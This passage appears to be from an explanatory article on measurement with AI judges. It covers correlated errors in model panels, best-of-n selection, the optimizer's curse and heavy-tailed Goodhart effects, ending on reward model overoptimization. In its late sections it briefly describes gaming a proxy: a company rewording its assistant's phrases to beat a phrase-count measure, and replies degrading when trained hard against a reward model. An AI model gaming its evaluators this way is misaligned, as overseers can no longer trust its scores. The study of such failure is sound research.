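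People's errors appeared to be more independent than the models'. Kohli estimated that ten human raters would count as 5.8 independent votes on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI. But each rater was simulated by drawing one of the 100 human labels at random for every item, so none had the lasting habits of real raters. The comparison also favours people because their majority label defines the correct answer. If most people misread a sentence in the same way, their mistake counts as correct, and the models that read the sentence correctly appear to share an error.

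### Cleverer ways to combine the votes

Kohli also tried replacing the simple majority with weighted votes. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene's method (1979) estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement among the judges, without gold labels. It scored 70.7% on MNLI, below the simple majority, probably because judges that make the same mistakes agree with each other and so look accurate. Its best result was on AlphaNLI, where it raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5%. Weighting judges by their measured accuracy, which does require gold labels, gained at most 0.2 points on any dataset. Weights that accounted for correlated errors gained 1.4 points on RewardBench but lost 2.5 on AlphaNLI.

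Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme could get a third independent vote from this panel. The results don't support such a strict limit on accuracy, because an evaluator can give all the weight to one judge. On SNLI, using only Claude Sonnet 4.5 would close 46% of the gap between the panel and the forecast. Finding the best judge requires gold labels. Some of its 6.5-point lead on these 1,000 items may be luck, but the lead is too large for luck to explain all of it.

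### When the human majority is the gold label

An error in this study is a disagreement with most of the 100 people who labelled the item, and on many items those people were divided. The labels come from ChaosNLI. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) reports that only three of the five original labellers had agreed on each of its SNLI and MNLI items. In Kohli's MNLI sample, at least 80% of people chose the same label on only 179 of the 1,000 items. A few items across the datasets had exact ties, such as 49 votes for each of two labels.

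On items like these, a judge can be marked wrong for a reasonable reading. Of the 51 MNLI items that all nine models got wrong, 36 were in the third of the sample where people disagreed most. On average, 35% of people gave the panel's answer. Some of the 22-point gap on MNLI is therefore a difference of interpretation, as with the replies in the condescension example that readers could judge either way.

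The low effective number is harder to attribute to the choice of items. It was 2.67 on the 179 items where people largely agreed, and 2.48 on AlphaNLI, whose items were not picked for disagreement because ChaosNLI covers that dataset's whole development set. It was lowest on RewardBench, which has fixed gold labels. So the models do tend to depart from the gold labels on the same items, but the MNLI result probably exaggerates how much this lowers accuracy.

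When people disagree, a panel can also be judged by how well it reproduces their disagreement. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) compared the share of 32 models choosing each label with the share of the 100 people choosing it. They then calculated how many randomly drawn people would estimate those human shares as well as the models did: 2.3 on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. When they counted only right and wrong answers, as Kohli did, the 32 models supplied between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes, no more than Kohli's nine. They project that 64 similar models would be worth at most about 0.1 people more than 32.

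### Better than the average judge, worse than the best

An earlier study, *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), recommended panels. It used a panel of three small models to decide whether answers to factual questions matched a reference answer. The table shows each judge's agreement with human labels, measured by kappa, on three sets of questions.

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
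|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets at less than a seventh of the cost. Kohli reconciles this with the newer result by saying that Verga and colleagues compared their panel with the average judge, but their table lists each member separately. The panel beat every member on two of the three sets, though by at most 0.014. Its lead over GPT-4 was larger, but much of that was due to the prompt. Telling GPT-4 not to overthink the task raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725.

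Kohli's explanation is still broadly right. When judges give numerical scores, the squared error of their average is never larger than the average of their squared errors, so by that measure a panel always does at least as well as its typical member. This isn't guaranteed for a majority vote, but voting usually helps. On MNLI, Kohli's nine judges averaged 67.5% and the panel reached 72.0%.

Whether a panel also beats its best member depends on how far ahead that member is and how much error the others share. In the condescension example, the average of nine raters has an error variance of 0.61, and adding more raters cannot bring it below 0.5. A single careful rater with an error variance of 0.4 would therefore beat any panel of ordinary raters. The small models in Verga and colleagues' panel were close in ability, so combining them did little harm. On SNLI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was well ahead,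 and the other eight judges outvoted it on items it had judged correctly.

An evaluator without gold labels doesn't know which judge is best, and a panel protects her from relying on a bad one. If she has enough gold labels to compare judges, she can use them to choose a better panel. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced one or two of them with models that ranked between 15th and 32nd. The best replacements raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points, because the strong models they removed had mostly duplicated each other's errors. Li and colleagues chose and scored these panels on the same items, so the gain on new items may be smaller.

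### Asking the same judge again

Having one rater score each reply repeatedly is cheaper than recruiting more raters, but it removes less error. Suppose the target has variance 1, and each rater's error has a variance of 0.5 that she shares with other raters and 1 that is her own. Of her own error variance, 0.6 comes from lasting quirks, such as a dislike of exclamation marks, and 0.4 from changes between one reading and the next. Averaging very many of her scores for each reply removes only the 0.4, leaving an error variance of 1.1. Her average score then correlates with the target at 0.69, compared with 0.82 for the average of very many different raters.

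Many language models repeat most of their errors when they judge the same answers again. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) built juries by sampling one model several times and taking the majority verdict. On LLMBar, a set of answer pairs designed to mislead judges, the errors of repeated samples correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 for models in the Qwen3 family and at 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Five samples from one model are therefore equivalent to about 1.0 independent vote for Qwen3 and 1.3 for MiniMax.

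Yang and colleagues compared two forecasts of each jury's accuracy. The first assumed independent votes and had a median error of 0.078 (nearly 8 percentage points) on LLMBar and 0.093 on another set, PandaLM. The second accounted for correlation between votes by giving each item its own probability that the judge gets it right. When the correlation is high, most of these probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so repeating the judge rarely changes the majority. The second forecast had median errors of only 0.008 and 0.004. The researchers estimated the correlation from the same votes whose accuracy they were forecasting, so these small errors show that one number describes the dependence well, but not that it would predict the accuracy of a new jury.

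Repeated votes can also be far from meeting the conditions of the jury theorem, as with their smallest model, which was right on 46.3% of LLMBar pairs. Because this is below half, five independent votes would have reduced its accuracy to about 43%. The actual jury of five scored 48.2%, close to the accuracy of a single verdict. Juries of different models were also less accurate than predicted for independent votes.

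Rankings of AI systems can also change more when a different judge is used than when the same judge is rerun. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each at a temperature of 0 and checked 15 expected orderings, such as a developer's top model beating its cheaper one. Twelve held in every run of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only eight of those held under every judge. The expected orderings are not gold labels, so this doesn't show which judge was right. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), rerunning a judge on one pair of models changed 21.2% of the verdicts on individual prompts, but most of those changes cancelled out and the overall score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points. Switching to a different judge moved it by up to four points.

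### How many repeats a stable verdict needs

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare pairs of answers to 29 questions, 50 times per pair at temperature 1.0. The answers were deliberately similar in quality. Yagubyan took the majority of the 50 verdicts as a reference and calculated how many repeats it would take for a majority vote to match that reference. A single verdict matched it 86.6% of the time.

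| Questions | Repeats for a 90% match | Repeats for a 95% match |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 3 | 11 |
| 14 with stable verdicts | 1 | 3 |
| 15 with unstable verdicts | 15 | More than 50 |

According to the paper's abstract, the 11 repeats needed for a 95% match rise to 15 on unstable questions, but 15 is the number for a 90% match. Unstable questions need so many repeats because of near-ties. A judge that prefers one answer 76% of the time needs nine repeats before its majority is at least 95% likely to favour that answer. If it prefers the answer 52% of the time, it needs nearly 1,700. The evaluator would do better to stop early and record a tie, since the extra repeats only show that the judge can barely tell the two answers apart.

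These numbers depend heavily on the judge and the task. When the temperature was lowered to 0, the share of verdicts that differed from the majority fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), the newer Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether AI agents had admitted to leaving a review unfinished. A single verdict matched the majority of eight verdicts 97.7% of the time, so repeats would have added little.

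A stable verdict can still be specific to one judge or one prompt. The two models in Yagubyan's study reached the same majority verdict on only 22 of the 29 questions. Rewording the prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

### Using disagreement to find doubtful verdicts

Even a panel that adds little accuracy can help an evaluator decide which verdicts to check. On Kohli's MNLI items, the panel was right 90.9% of the time when all nine judges agreed and 63.1% of the time when they didn't. An evaluator who can have people review some of the items should therefore start with the split votes. But unanimous verdicts were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if the judges had been independent.

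Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, developed a risk score for individual panel verdicts that needs no gold labels. It combines the panel's overall uncertainty with how far each judge departs from what the others' answers predict and, where the data allow, how much the verdicts change when the evaluator swaps the answers or rewords the instructions. On multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, a panel of 17 judges was wrong 23% of the time. On the half of the items with the lowest risk scores, it was wrong 6.2% of the time, compared with 7.9% for the best of four simpler methods. On LLMBar, a panel of five was wrong 37% of the time overall and still wrong 24% of the time on the lowest-risk half.

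Errors that every judge makes with confidence are the hardest to detect with such a score, because the judges agree and their verdicts may not change when the prompt does. *JuryProbe* (2026) deals with this problem in fact-checking, where several judges can miss the same false claim. It checks high-risk approvals against outside evidence, even when the panel agrees.

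## Choosing the highest score

A developer may have a language model write 16 replies to one question and send the user the reply that a judge scores highest, which is called best-of-n selection. Similarly, a funding agency may support the proposals with the best reviews. The winners' scores usually exaggerate how good the winners are, even if the judge is unbiased and nobody has tried to influence it.

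Manheim and Garrabrant divide Goodhart's law into four kinds of failure. The definitions here follow the summary in *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020).

- Regressional failure happens because the proxy differs from the target by some error, so the highest proxy values tend to contain large errors.
- Extremal failure happens when the relationship between proxy and target changes at extreme values.
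- Causal failure happens when the proxy and the target are correlated but changing the proxy does not change the target.
- Adversarial failure happens when someone games the proxy.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates regressional failure with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player. This kind of failure can occur without an adversary or any change in anyone's behaviour. It affects every choice based on a proxy that correlates imperfectly with the target.

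### How much of the winner's lead is real

Suppose the evaluator wants to show the assistant's developers a condescending reply, and picks the one her rater scored highest. Among the six replies in the original table, this is reply 4, which scored 7.5 but has a true condescension of 6. Its score is 2.5 points above the mean, of which 1 point is real and 1.5 points are the rater's error.

We can work out what to expect in general if the target and the error both follow normal distributions (bell curves). As in the original example, all the error is private, the variance of T is 1 and the variance of J is 2.5.

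1. The error is unrelated to T, so the covariance of T and J is just the variance of T, which is 1.
2. Split T's distance from the mean into a part that follows the score and a remainder: T − 5 = 0.40 × (J − 5) + remainder.
3. The covariance of the remainder with J is 1 − 0.40 × 2.5 = 0.
4. Under these normal distributions, two quantities with zero covariance are independent, so the remainder averages zero at every score.

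This leaves

expected T = 5 + 0.40 × (J − 5)

The multiplier is the variance of the target divided by the variance of the scores. It equals the reliability, 0.40, when the raters share no error.

The highest of 16 random draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation of J is 1.58, so the highest-scoring reply is 2.79 points above the mean on average. Its expected true lead is 0.40 × 2.79, or 1.12 points. A perfect judge would choose a reply with an average true lead of 1.77 points.

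| Replies to choose from | Winner's lead in score | Winner's true lead | True lead under a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.63 | 0.65 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.79 | 1.12 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.96 | 1.59 | 2.51 |

The winner's true lead keeps growing as the evaluator adds replies. But error always makes up 60% of its lead in score, so the exaggeration grows too. The same figures apply with the signs reversed if she wants the least condescending reply.

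In every row, the rater achieves 63% of the gain that a perfect judge would achieve, because the rater's correlation with the target is 0.63. Under normal distributions, choosing the highest score achieves a share of the possible gain equal to the score's correlation with the target.

### What rescoring the winner can reveal

In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this problem the optimizer's curse. The option with the highest estimated value will on average turn out worse than its estimate, even when each estimate is unbiased. Although the rater's errors average zero over all 16 replies, the winner's error averages well above zero, because a large positive error helps a reply win.

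One check is to have a new rater score the winning reply. Her private error did not affect the choice, so it averages zero. If the raters share no error, her score will average 1.12 points above the mean, which is the winner's true lead.

The check is less informative when the raters all dislike long replies. Each part of the score contributes to the winner's lead in proportion to its variance.

| Part of the score | Variance | Contribution to the winner's lead |
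|---|---|---|
| Target, T | 1 | 1.12 |
| Shared error, B | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| Private error, E | 1 | 1.12 |
| Total | 2.5 | 2.79 |

A new rater would still score the winner 1.68 points above the mean, the sum of the first two contributions. That overestimates the true lead by half, though the evaluator might reasonably think she had removed the exaggeration because the lead fell from 2.79 to 1.68.

Choosing with a very large panel makes the problem harder to see. The panel's averages contain only T and B, so the winner leads by 2.16 points and would lead by the same amount if a second panel rescored the replies. Only 1.44 points of that lead are real. The word counter would do worse, even though it matched the raters better than the phrase counter did. It would pick the longest reply, which the raters would score about 1.25 points above the mean although it is no more condescending than average.

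*Embedded Agency* describes regressional failure as apparently the easiest kind to beat, since one can "just use Bayes!" Using Bayes' rule here means moving each score towards the mean, as in the equation for expected T. If all the scores are equally reliable, this corrects the forecast but doesn't change which reply is chosen, because the replies stay in the same order.

When some scores are more reliable than others, the best choice may not be the reply with the highest score. Suppose the average score is 5, one reply scored 8 from a single rater, and another averaged 7 over four independent raters. If the raters have only private error, the expected true leads are 0.40 × 3 = 1.20 and 0.73 × 2 = 1.45, so the reply with the lower score is the better choice. To make this correction, an evaluator must know how much of the variance comes from the target. Raters with a shared bias produce a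 reliability of 0.60, and an evaluator who used that figure would forecast a true lead of 1.68 for the best of 16 replies. This forecast is too high because it treats the shared bias as part of the target, and she would make the same mistake by rescoring the reply.

### Mistakes in selecting applicants

A funding agency that selects many proposals at once may want to know how many of its choices are wrong. Bartoš and Martinková (2022), in *Assessing quality of selection procedures*, calculate this from the raters' reliability. They assume that true ability and rating errors are normally distributed, and that the applicants with the highest average ratings win.

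Their "false positive rate" is the share of selected applicants who are not among the truly best, where the truly best group is the same size as the selected one. (The term more often means the share of unsuitable cases that a test accepts.) It depends only on the reliability of the averaged ratings and the share of applicants selected. Ability and average rating correlate at the square root of the reliability, so the calculation asks how often two normal quantities with that correlation both land in the top group. When the procedure selects half of the applicants, the answer has a simple form:

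false positive rate = 1/2 − arcsin(√reliability)/π

If the evaluator used one rater with a reliability of 0.40 to pick the more condescending half of a large set of replies, about 28% of the replies she picked would belong in the other half.

Bartoš and Martinková apply the method to published figures on grant reviews. For 2,076 proposals to the US National Institutes of Health, a single reviewer's rating had a reliability of 0.34, each proposal had 2.79 reviewers on average, and the agency funded 18%. These figures imply a reliability of 0.59 for the averaged ratings and a false positive rate of 39.7%. Across the agencies they examined, the false positive rate ranged from 18%, at an agency that funded about half its proposals, to 75%, at one that funded 5% and used two reviewers per proposal, with a single-reviewer reliability of 0.14. Most of the variation came from how selective the agencies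 were.

Most of the wrongly funded proposals fall just below the funding cutoff, so the 40% rate overstates the loss in quality. If the scores are normally distributed, choosing by ratings with a reliability of 0.59 achieves √0.59, or 77%, of the gain in average quality that a perfect choice would bring. The calculation also relies on averages across scientific fields, and agencies often consider more than the ratings.

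The false positive rate is a lower bound because the method treats everything reviewers agree on as true ability. When the raters in the condescension example share a bias, their reliability is 0.60 and the formula gives 22% for selecting half of the replies. The real rate is still 28%, because a single rater's correlation with the target hasn't changed. The bound applies to the expected rate, so the rate in a single funding round can fall below it by chance.

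### Choosing among four chatbot replies

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested how well a language-model judge selects replies. The test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and four serious replies to each prompt from Llama models. GPT-5 scored every reply from 0 to 100, and the highest-scoring reply was selected, with ties broken at random.

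To measure success, he used reference labels between 0 and 1 that came with the released data. The paper takes these labels as given and does not explain who or what assigned them, so they may not be human judgments. Landesberg calls them the "oracle" but accepts that they are still proxies for true quality. His main measure, recovery, is the share of the possible improvement over a random choice:

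recovery = (judge's choice − random choice) / (best choice − random choice)

Each term is the average reference label of the replies chosen in that way.

The judge's scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 over all prompts and replies, but its recovery was only 21.0%. It picked the best reply for 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for guessing.

The overall correlation of 0.47 is misleading because it combines agreement about differences between prompts with agreement about replies to the same prompt. Some prompts get high scores whichever reply the judge reads, and others get low scores. These differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference labels. Matching them raises the overall correlation but doesn't help a judge choose between replies to the same prompt. When Landesberg subtracted each prompt's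 average, the correlation fell to 0.27. Based on his figures, agreement within prompts contributed only about 0.06 of the overall correlation.

If the scores had followed normal distributions without ties, a within-prompt correlation of 0.27 would have given a recovery of 27%. Ties probably explain much of the shortfall. The judge could use any whole number from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and it gave both replies the same score in 66.5% of pairs. The reference labels tied in only 16.1% of pairs. In a subset of 500 prompts, at least two replies shared the top score for 99% of prompts, so nearly every choice was partly random. Averaging five scores per reply reduced that share to 29%.

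Five other runs on a shared sample of about 500 prompts show the same gap.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Recovery is close to the within-prompt correlation in every row, as the rule for normal distributions predicts. GPT-5.2's lead is hard to interpret without knowing where the reference labels came from. If a language model produced them, a judge similar to that model could match them partly by making the same errors.

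A separate test on mathematics problems avoids this doubt because the answers are objectively right or wrong. On 512 problems with 32 answers each, the overall correlation was 0.38, the within-problem correlation was 0.30 and recovery was 30%. The gap between the two correlations was smaller because most of the variation was between answers to the same problem.

Easy comparisons can also make a judge look better than it is. Including the data's deliberately unhelpful reply to each prompt raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at telling the serious replies apart. Like range restriction, this effect comes from the choice of items. An evaluator should test a judge on replies as similar to each other as those it will have to choose between.

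### Asking which reply is better

Landesberg also had GPT-5 compare two replies directly instead of scoring each one separately. On 7,000 pairs, this reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. Direct comparison picked up many differences that the separate scores had missed. When those scores tied but the reference labels differed, GPT-5 nearly always picked a winner, and it was right 78.5% of the time.

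The improvement applies to choosing between two replies, and 500 of the pairs included an unhelpful reply that was easy to reject. Results for choosing among four were mixed. On 3,741 prompts, combining whatever comparisons were available raised recovery from 20.7% to 51.3%, but almost none of the prompts had all six possible comparisons. When Landesberg ran all six, direct comparison recovered less than separate scores and used at least twice as many tokens. Recovery fell from 26.2% to 12.3% for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts. These samples are small, and GPT-5's recovery with separate scores was 79.8% here but 21.0% in the main study, so neither result reliably predicts recovery on another set of prompts.

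Rescaling the scores without changing their order raised the judges' overall correlation by about 23% on average but left recovery almost unchanged, because such rescaling cannot change which reply wins unless it creates or breaks ties. Landesberg suggests that best-of-four selection becomes useful at a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4. This threshold is rough, because the same curve predicts 25% recovery at a correlation of 0.17, while GPT-5 reached only 21.0% at 0.27.

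### Why rare, very large errors matter

The results for the best of 16 depend on the errors following a normal distribution, in which very large errors are rare. In a normal distribution, fewer than 1% of the errors that reach four standard deviations also reach five. If the chance of an error larger than x instead falls in proportion to 1/x³, about half do. Such a distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

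Each of the six replies had a true condescension of 4 or 6. Suppose both values are equally common in a larger set, and the scoring scale has no upper limit. The table gives the probability that a reply's true value is 6, depending on how far its score is above the mean. Both kinds of error have a variance of 1.5, and the heavy-tailed error follows a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom.

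| Score above the mean | Normal error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 89% | 95% |
| 2.5 | 97% | 93% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 82% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 69% |
| 50 | Over 99.9% | 54% |

If the error is normally distributed, a higher score is always stronger evidence of condescension, but if the error is heavy-tailed, the evidence is strongest at about 1.6 points above the mean and weakens beyond that. A score 50 points above the mean must contain a very large error, and an error that large is almost as likely on a reply whose true score is 4 as on one whose true score is 6.

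Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. They assume that the error is independent of the target and has a sufficiently heavier tail. As the evaluator raises the score a reply must reach, the average target value of the replies that pass eventually returns to the average for all replies, because the selection then favours only large errors.

The proof divides the replies that pass according to their true value. Suppose a reply has to score 25 points above the mean.

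- Replies within 4 points of the true mean need an error of roughly 21 to 29. For a sufficiently heavy tail and a high enough threshold, errors across such a range are almost equally likely, so selection barely favours the better replies in this group.
- Replies with a true lead between 4 and 21 need a fairly large target value and a fairly large error together. This is rarer than one very large error.
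- Replies with a true lead above 21 are too rare to matter, because the target's tail is lighter than the error's.
- Replies more than 4 points below the mean are uncommon and need an even larger error.

Nearly all the replies that pass therefore have target values in the ordinary range, so their average target value is ordinary too. If the target has no upper limit and the error's tail is light enough, as with normal error, the average instead rises without limit.

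"Catastrophic" here means losing the whole benefit of selection. The result still can't be worse on average than a random choice when the error is independent of the target. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a technical blog post on the same result, gives a short proof. For any fixed error, requiring a high score amounts to requiring a high target value, which cannot lower the average target value. Averaging over all the errors therefore cannot lower it either.

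Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models, which are programs trained on human preferences to score replies. The scores that one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. Its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to classify. A search for strings with unusually high scores found none extreme enough to produce the catastrophic result. This is mildly reassuring, but a light tail in the scores only suggests a light tail in the errors, and 16,000 samples provide little evidence about one-in-a-million mistakes.

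Limiting the scale limits the errors, since a rater who can give at most 10 cannot score a reply 50 points above the mean. But a courteous reply whose rating is greatly inflated by error can still tie at 10 with one that is actually condescending. A cap may also hide differences that matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading program, which would have no incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses if its reward stopped counting them.

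### How much selection is too much

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) also start with a proxy equal to the target plus independent error. They track how the correlation between proxy and target among the top-scoring items changes as selection becomes stricter. They call Goodhart's law weak if this correlation approaches zero and strong if it becomes negative.

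With a normal target and normal error, the correlation between the proxy and the target among the top items falls to zero very slowly as selection gets stricter, and the target keeps improving. With a target spread evenly between 0 and 1 and exponential error, the target improves and then levels off. If the error instead follows a power law, which has a heavy tail, the average target value first rises and then drops back to what a random choice would give. In one example, this happens even though the proxy and the target correlate at 0.99999 over all items.

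The correlation turns negative because large power-law errors tend to overshoot the minimum needed to pass. In one example, they exceed it by two thirds on average. If the passing score is 10, an item with a target value of 0 needs an error of at least 10, and such items that pass have an average score of 16.7. An item with a target value of 1 needs an error of only 9, and such items that pass have an average score of 16. Among the items that pass, the worse ones therefore have higher scores on average.

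El-Mhamdi and Hoang use such cases to suggest how selective an evaluator can safely be. At a correlation of 0.9, she should keep at least the top 49% of items. To keep only the top 1%, she would need a correlation of 0.99995. These limits are far too strict as a general rule. The rater in the condescension example correlates with the target at only 0.63, but with normal error the highest-scoring of 100 replies is still a better choice than the highest-scoring of 16. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's own results also vary widely. When the target also had a heavy tail, but a lighter one than the error's, the strong effect appeared only when selecting about one item in four million.

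### When the error depends on the target

These results mostly assume that a judge's errors are unrelated to what it is judging, which seems unlikely. Some kinds of reply may be harder to judge than others, and whatever makes a reply mislead a judge may also make it bad. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption doesn't seem to hold in practice, and suspect this is why training a language model against a reward model can lower quality even when the reward model's scores have light tails.

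Kwa and colleagues show that the good result for normal error is fragile. Suppose the target has a standard deviation of 1 and the error is normal with a variance of 4. If the error is independent of the target, the average target value rises without limit as the required score rises. But if a more accurate judge makes these errors only on replies within one standard deviation of the mean target value, and scores all others perfectly, very high scores come almost entirely from ordinary replies with large errors, because replies with extreme target values are much rarer. Kwa and colleagues say the average target value then tends to zero. The limit should be 1, since normal error still favours the best of the ordinary replies, but they are right that removing the judge's errors on extreme replies limits how far selection can raise the average.

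Dependent errors can also make selection worse than a random choice, even if the judge is unbiased at every level of the target. Suppose 4% of the assistant's replies are elaborately polite, and each has a true condescension of 3. The judge mistakes a quarter of these for sarcasm and scores them 9. It scores the other three quarters 1, so its errors on polite replies average zero. It scores all other replies perfectly, and their true values are normally distributed with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.

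This judge's scores correlate with the target at 0.84, compared with 0.63 for the original rater. The highest-scoring of 16 replies has an average true condescension of about 6.2, above the overall average of 4.92. The highest-scoring of 100 averages only about 4.65, which is worse than picking a reply at random, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a polite reply that the judge has mistaken for sarcasm. Over 99% of the replies that score 9 or more are polite.

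El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that choosing the highest score can do unlimited damage. In their construction, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every target value, but its tail is heavier for worse items. As selection becomes stricter, the items with the highest scores therefore get worse.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose stated preferences drift towards whatever they have already seen. The proxy for the user's satisfaction underestimated this drift, but still correlated at 0.8 with actual satisfaction. Out of 100,000 versions of the system, the one with the highest proxy score had a satisfaction score of 986, while the best available had 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not regard this simple simulation as compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that the version with the highest proxy score can be a very poor choice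 even when the proxy correlates strongly with satisfaction overall.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, study two kinds of dependence in more detail. In one, the target and the error are normal and may be correlated. Write a for the variance of the target, b for the variance of the error and c for their covariance. For a high required score, measured as a distance m above the mean, the average target value of the items that pass is approximately

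(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m

The correlation between proxy and target among these items still falls to zero, but the target keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign. They assume that the target varies more than the error. The rater in the condescension example would not meet this assumption, because the target's variance is 1 and the error's is 1.5. But their formula is positive whenever a + c, the covariance of the proxy with the target, is positive. In the normally distributed case, selection therefore helps as long as the score and the target are positively correlated.

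In the other case, the target follows an exponential distribution with a minimum of 0 and a mean of 1. The error has a heavy tail and tends to be largest when the target is small. As selection gets stricter, the average target value of the selected items falls towards 0, the worst possible result. If the error were independent of the target, that average could not fall below 1.

Heavier tails do more damage when the error is independent, but here the target falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. If the required score is ten times the smallest possible error, the average target value is approximately 0.01 for an error whose density falls as 1/x³ and 0.001 for one whose density falls as 1/x⁴. Although this is a single constructed example, it shows that an evaluator needs to know which replies receive the largest errors, as well as how large those errors are, to judge the risk. She may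 not learn this from gold labels for a random sample, since only about one reply in 100 in the sarcasm example is a polite one scored 9. With gold labels for the highest-scoring replies, she would see the problem almost immediately.

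## When people or systems work to raise the score

Training an assistant on a judge's scores, unlike using them to choose the best of 16 replies, changes what the assistant writes. The judge soon has to score replies that differ from any the evaluator tested it on. People can also change the work being scored, as the Texarkana contractors did when they taught pupils the answers to test items.

### Extremal, causal and adversarial failure

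Manheim and Garrabrant describe regressional failure, which any selection on an imperfect score produces, and three other kinds of failure that matter more once someone tries to raise the score.

Extremal failure happens when pressure to improve the score pushes replies into a range where the proxy no longer follows the target. Suppose the evaluator writes a program that counts the sentences of explanation in each reply. The replies in her sample have three to ten, and those with fewer tend to be less condescending. The developers then train the assistant to lower the count. When the count reaches zero, the assistant answers a worried patient with "No.", which is more condescending than the five sentences of explanation it used to write. The pattern was real for the replies in her sample, but none of them were that short.

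Causal failure can arise when the proxy and the target have a common cause. An impatient tone might produce both the phrase "as I already explained" and the rest of a condescending reply. If the developers filter out the stock phrases, all six counts in the original table drop to 0, but average condescension stays at 5, or falls slightly if the phrases themselves were grating.

Adversarial failure requires a person or system that uses knowledge of the measure to defeat it. Suppose the company that sells the assistant earns a bonus for low phrase counts. It gets the list and has the assistant write "as we have seen" in place of a listed phrase. Unlike the developers, whose filter misleads the evaluator by accident, the company is looking for gaps in her measure, and it will look for another when she extends the list.

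### Agreement can rise while validity falls

Pressure can also change how much each part of a judged score varies. Suppose the developers train the assistant to lower its condescension scores, and the raters share the mistaken dislike of long replies. Training then rewards both a better tone and shorter text. The tone improves most where it was worst, so the replies become more alike in tone and the variance of T falls from 1 to 0.25. Length varies more, because some questions fit into one sentence and others still need a page, and this raises the variance of the shared error B from 0.5 to 1.5. The raters' private error does not change.

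| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the target, T | 1 | 0.25 |
| Variance of the shared error, B | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Variance of the private error, E | 1 | 1 |
| Agreement between two raters (reliability) | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| One rater's correlation with the target | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Correlation of the average of very many raters with the target | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| Word counter's correlation with one rater | 0.45 | 0.74 |

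Reliability after training is (0.25 + 1.5)/2.75, or 0.64, and the correlation with the target is √(0.25/2.75), or 0.30. An evaluator who monitored only agreement would conclude that her raters had improved slightly. The word counter, which does not measure condescension, would look like a much better predictor than before.

Part of the fall in validity comes from range restriction, which would occur even if training had only improved the tone. If the variance of T had fallen to 0.25 and nothing else had changed, the correlation would have dropped to 0.38. But agreement would also have dropped, from 0.60 to 0.43, which might have prompted the evaluator to investigate. The growth in shared error removes this warning.

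In this example, the replies are less condescending on average, even though the correlation is lower. But the average score fell partly because the replies are shorter, so only part of the drop reflects less condescension. The scores are also now a poor guide to which replies are still condescending.

### A gold model in place of people

By 2022 researchers had often noticed that a language model's replies get worse when developers optimise them too hard against a reward model. Measuring the effect carefully would have taken a very large number of human labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) made the first systematic measurement by using a model in place of human labellers.

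1. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. This was the gold model.
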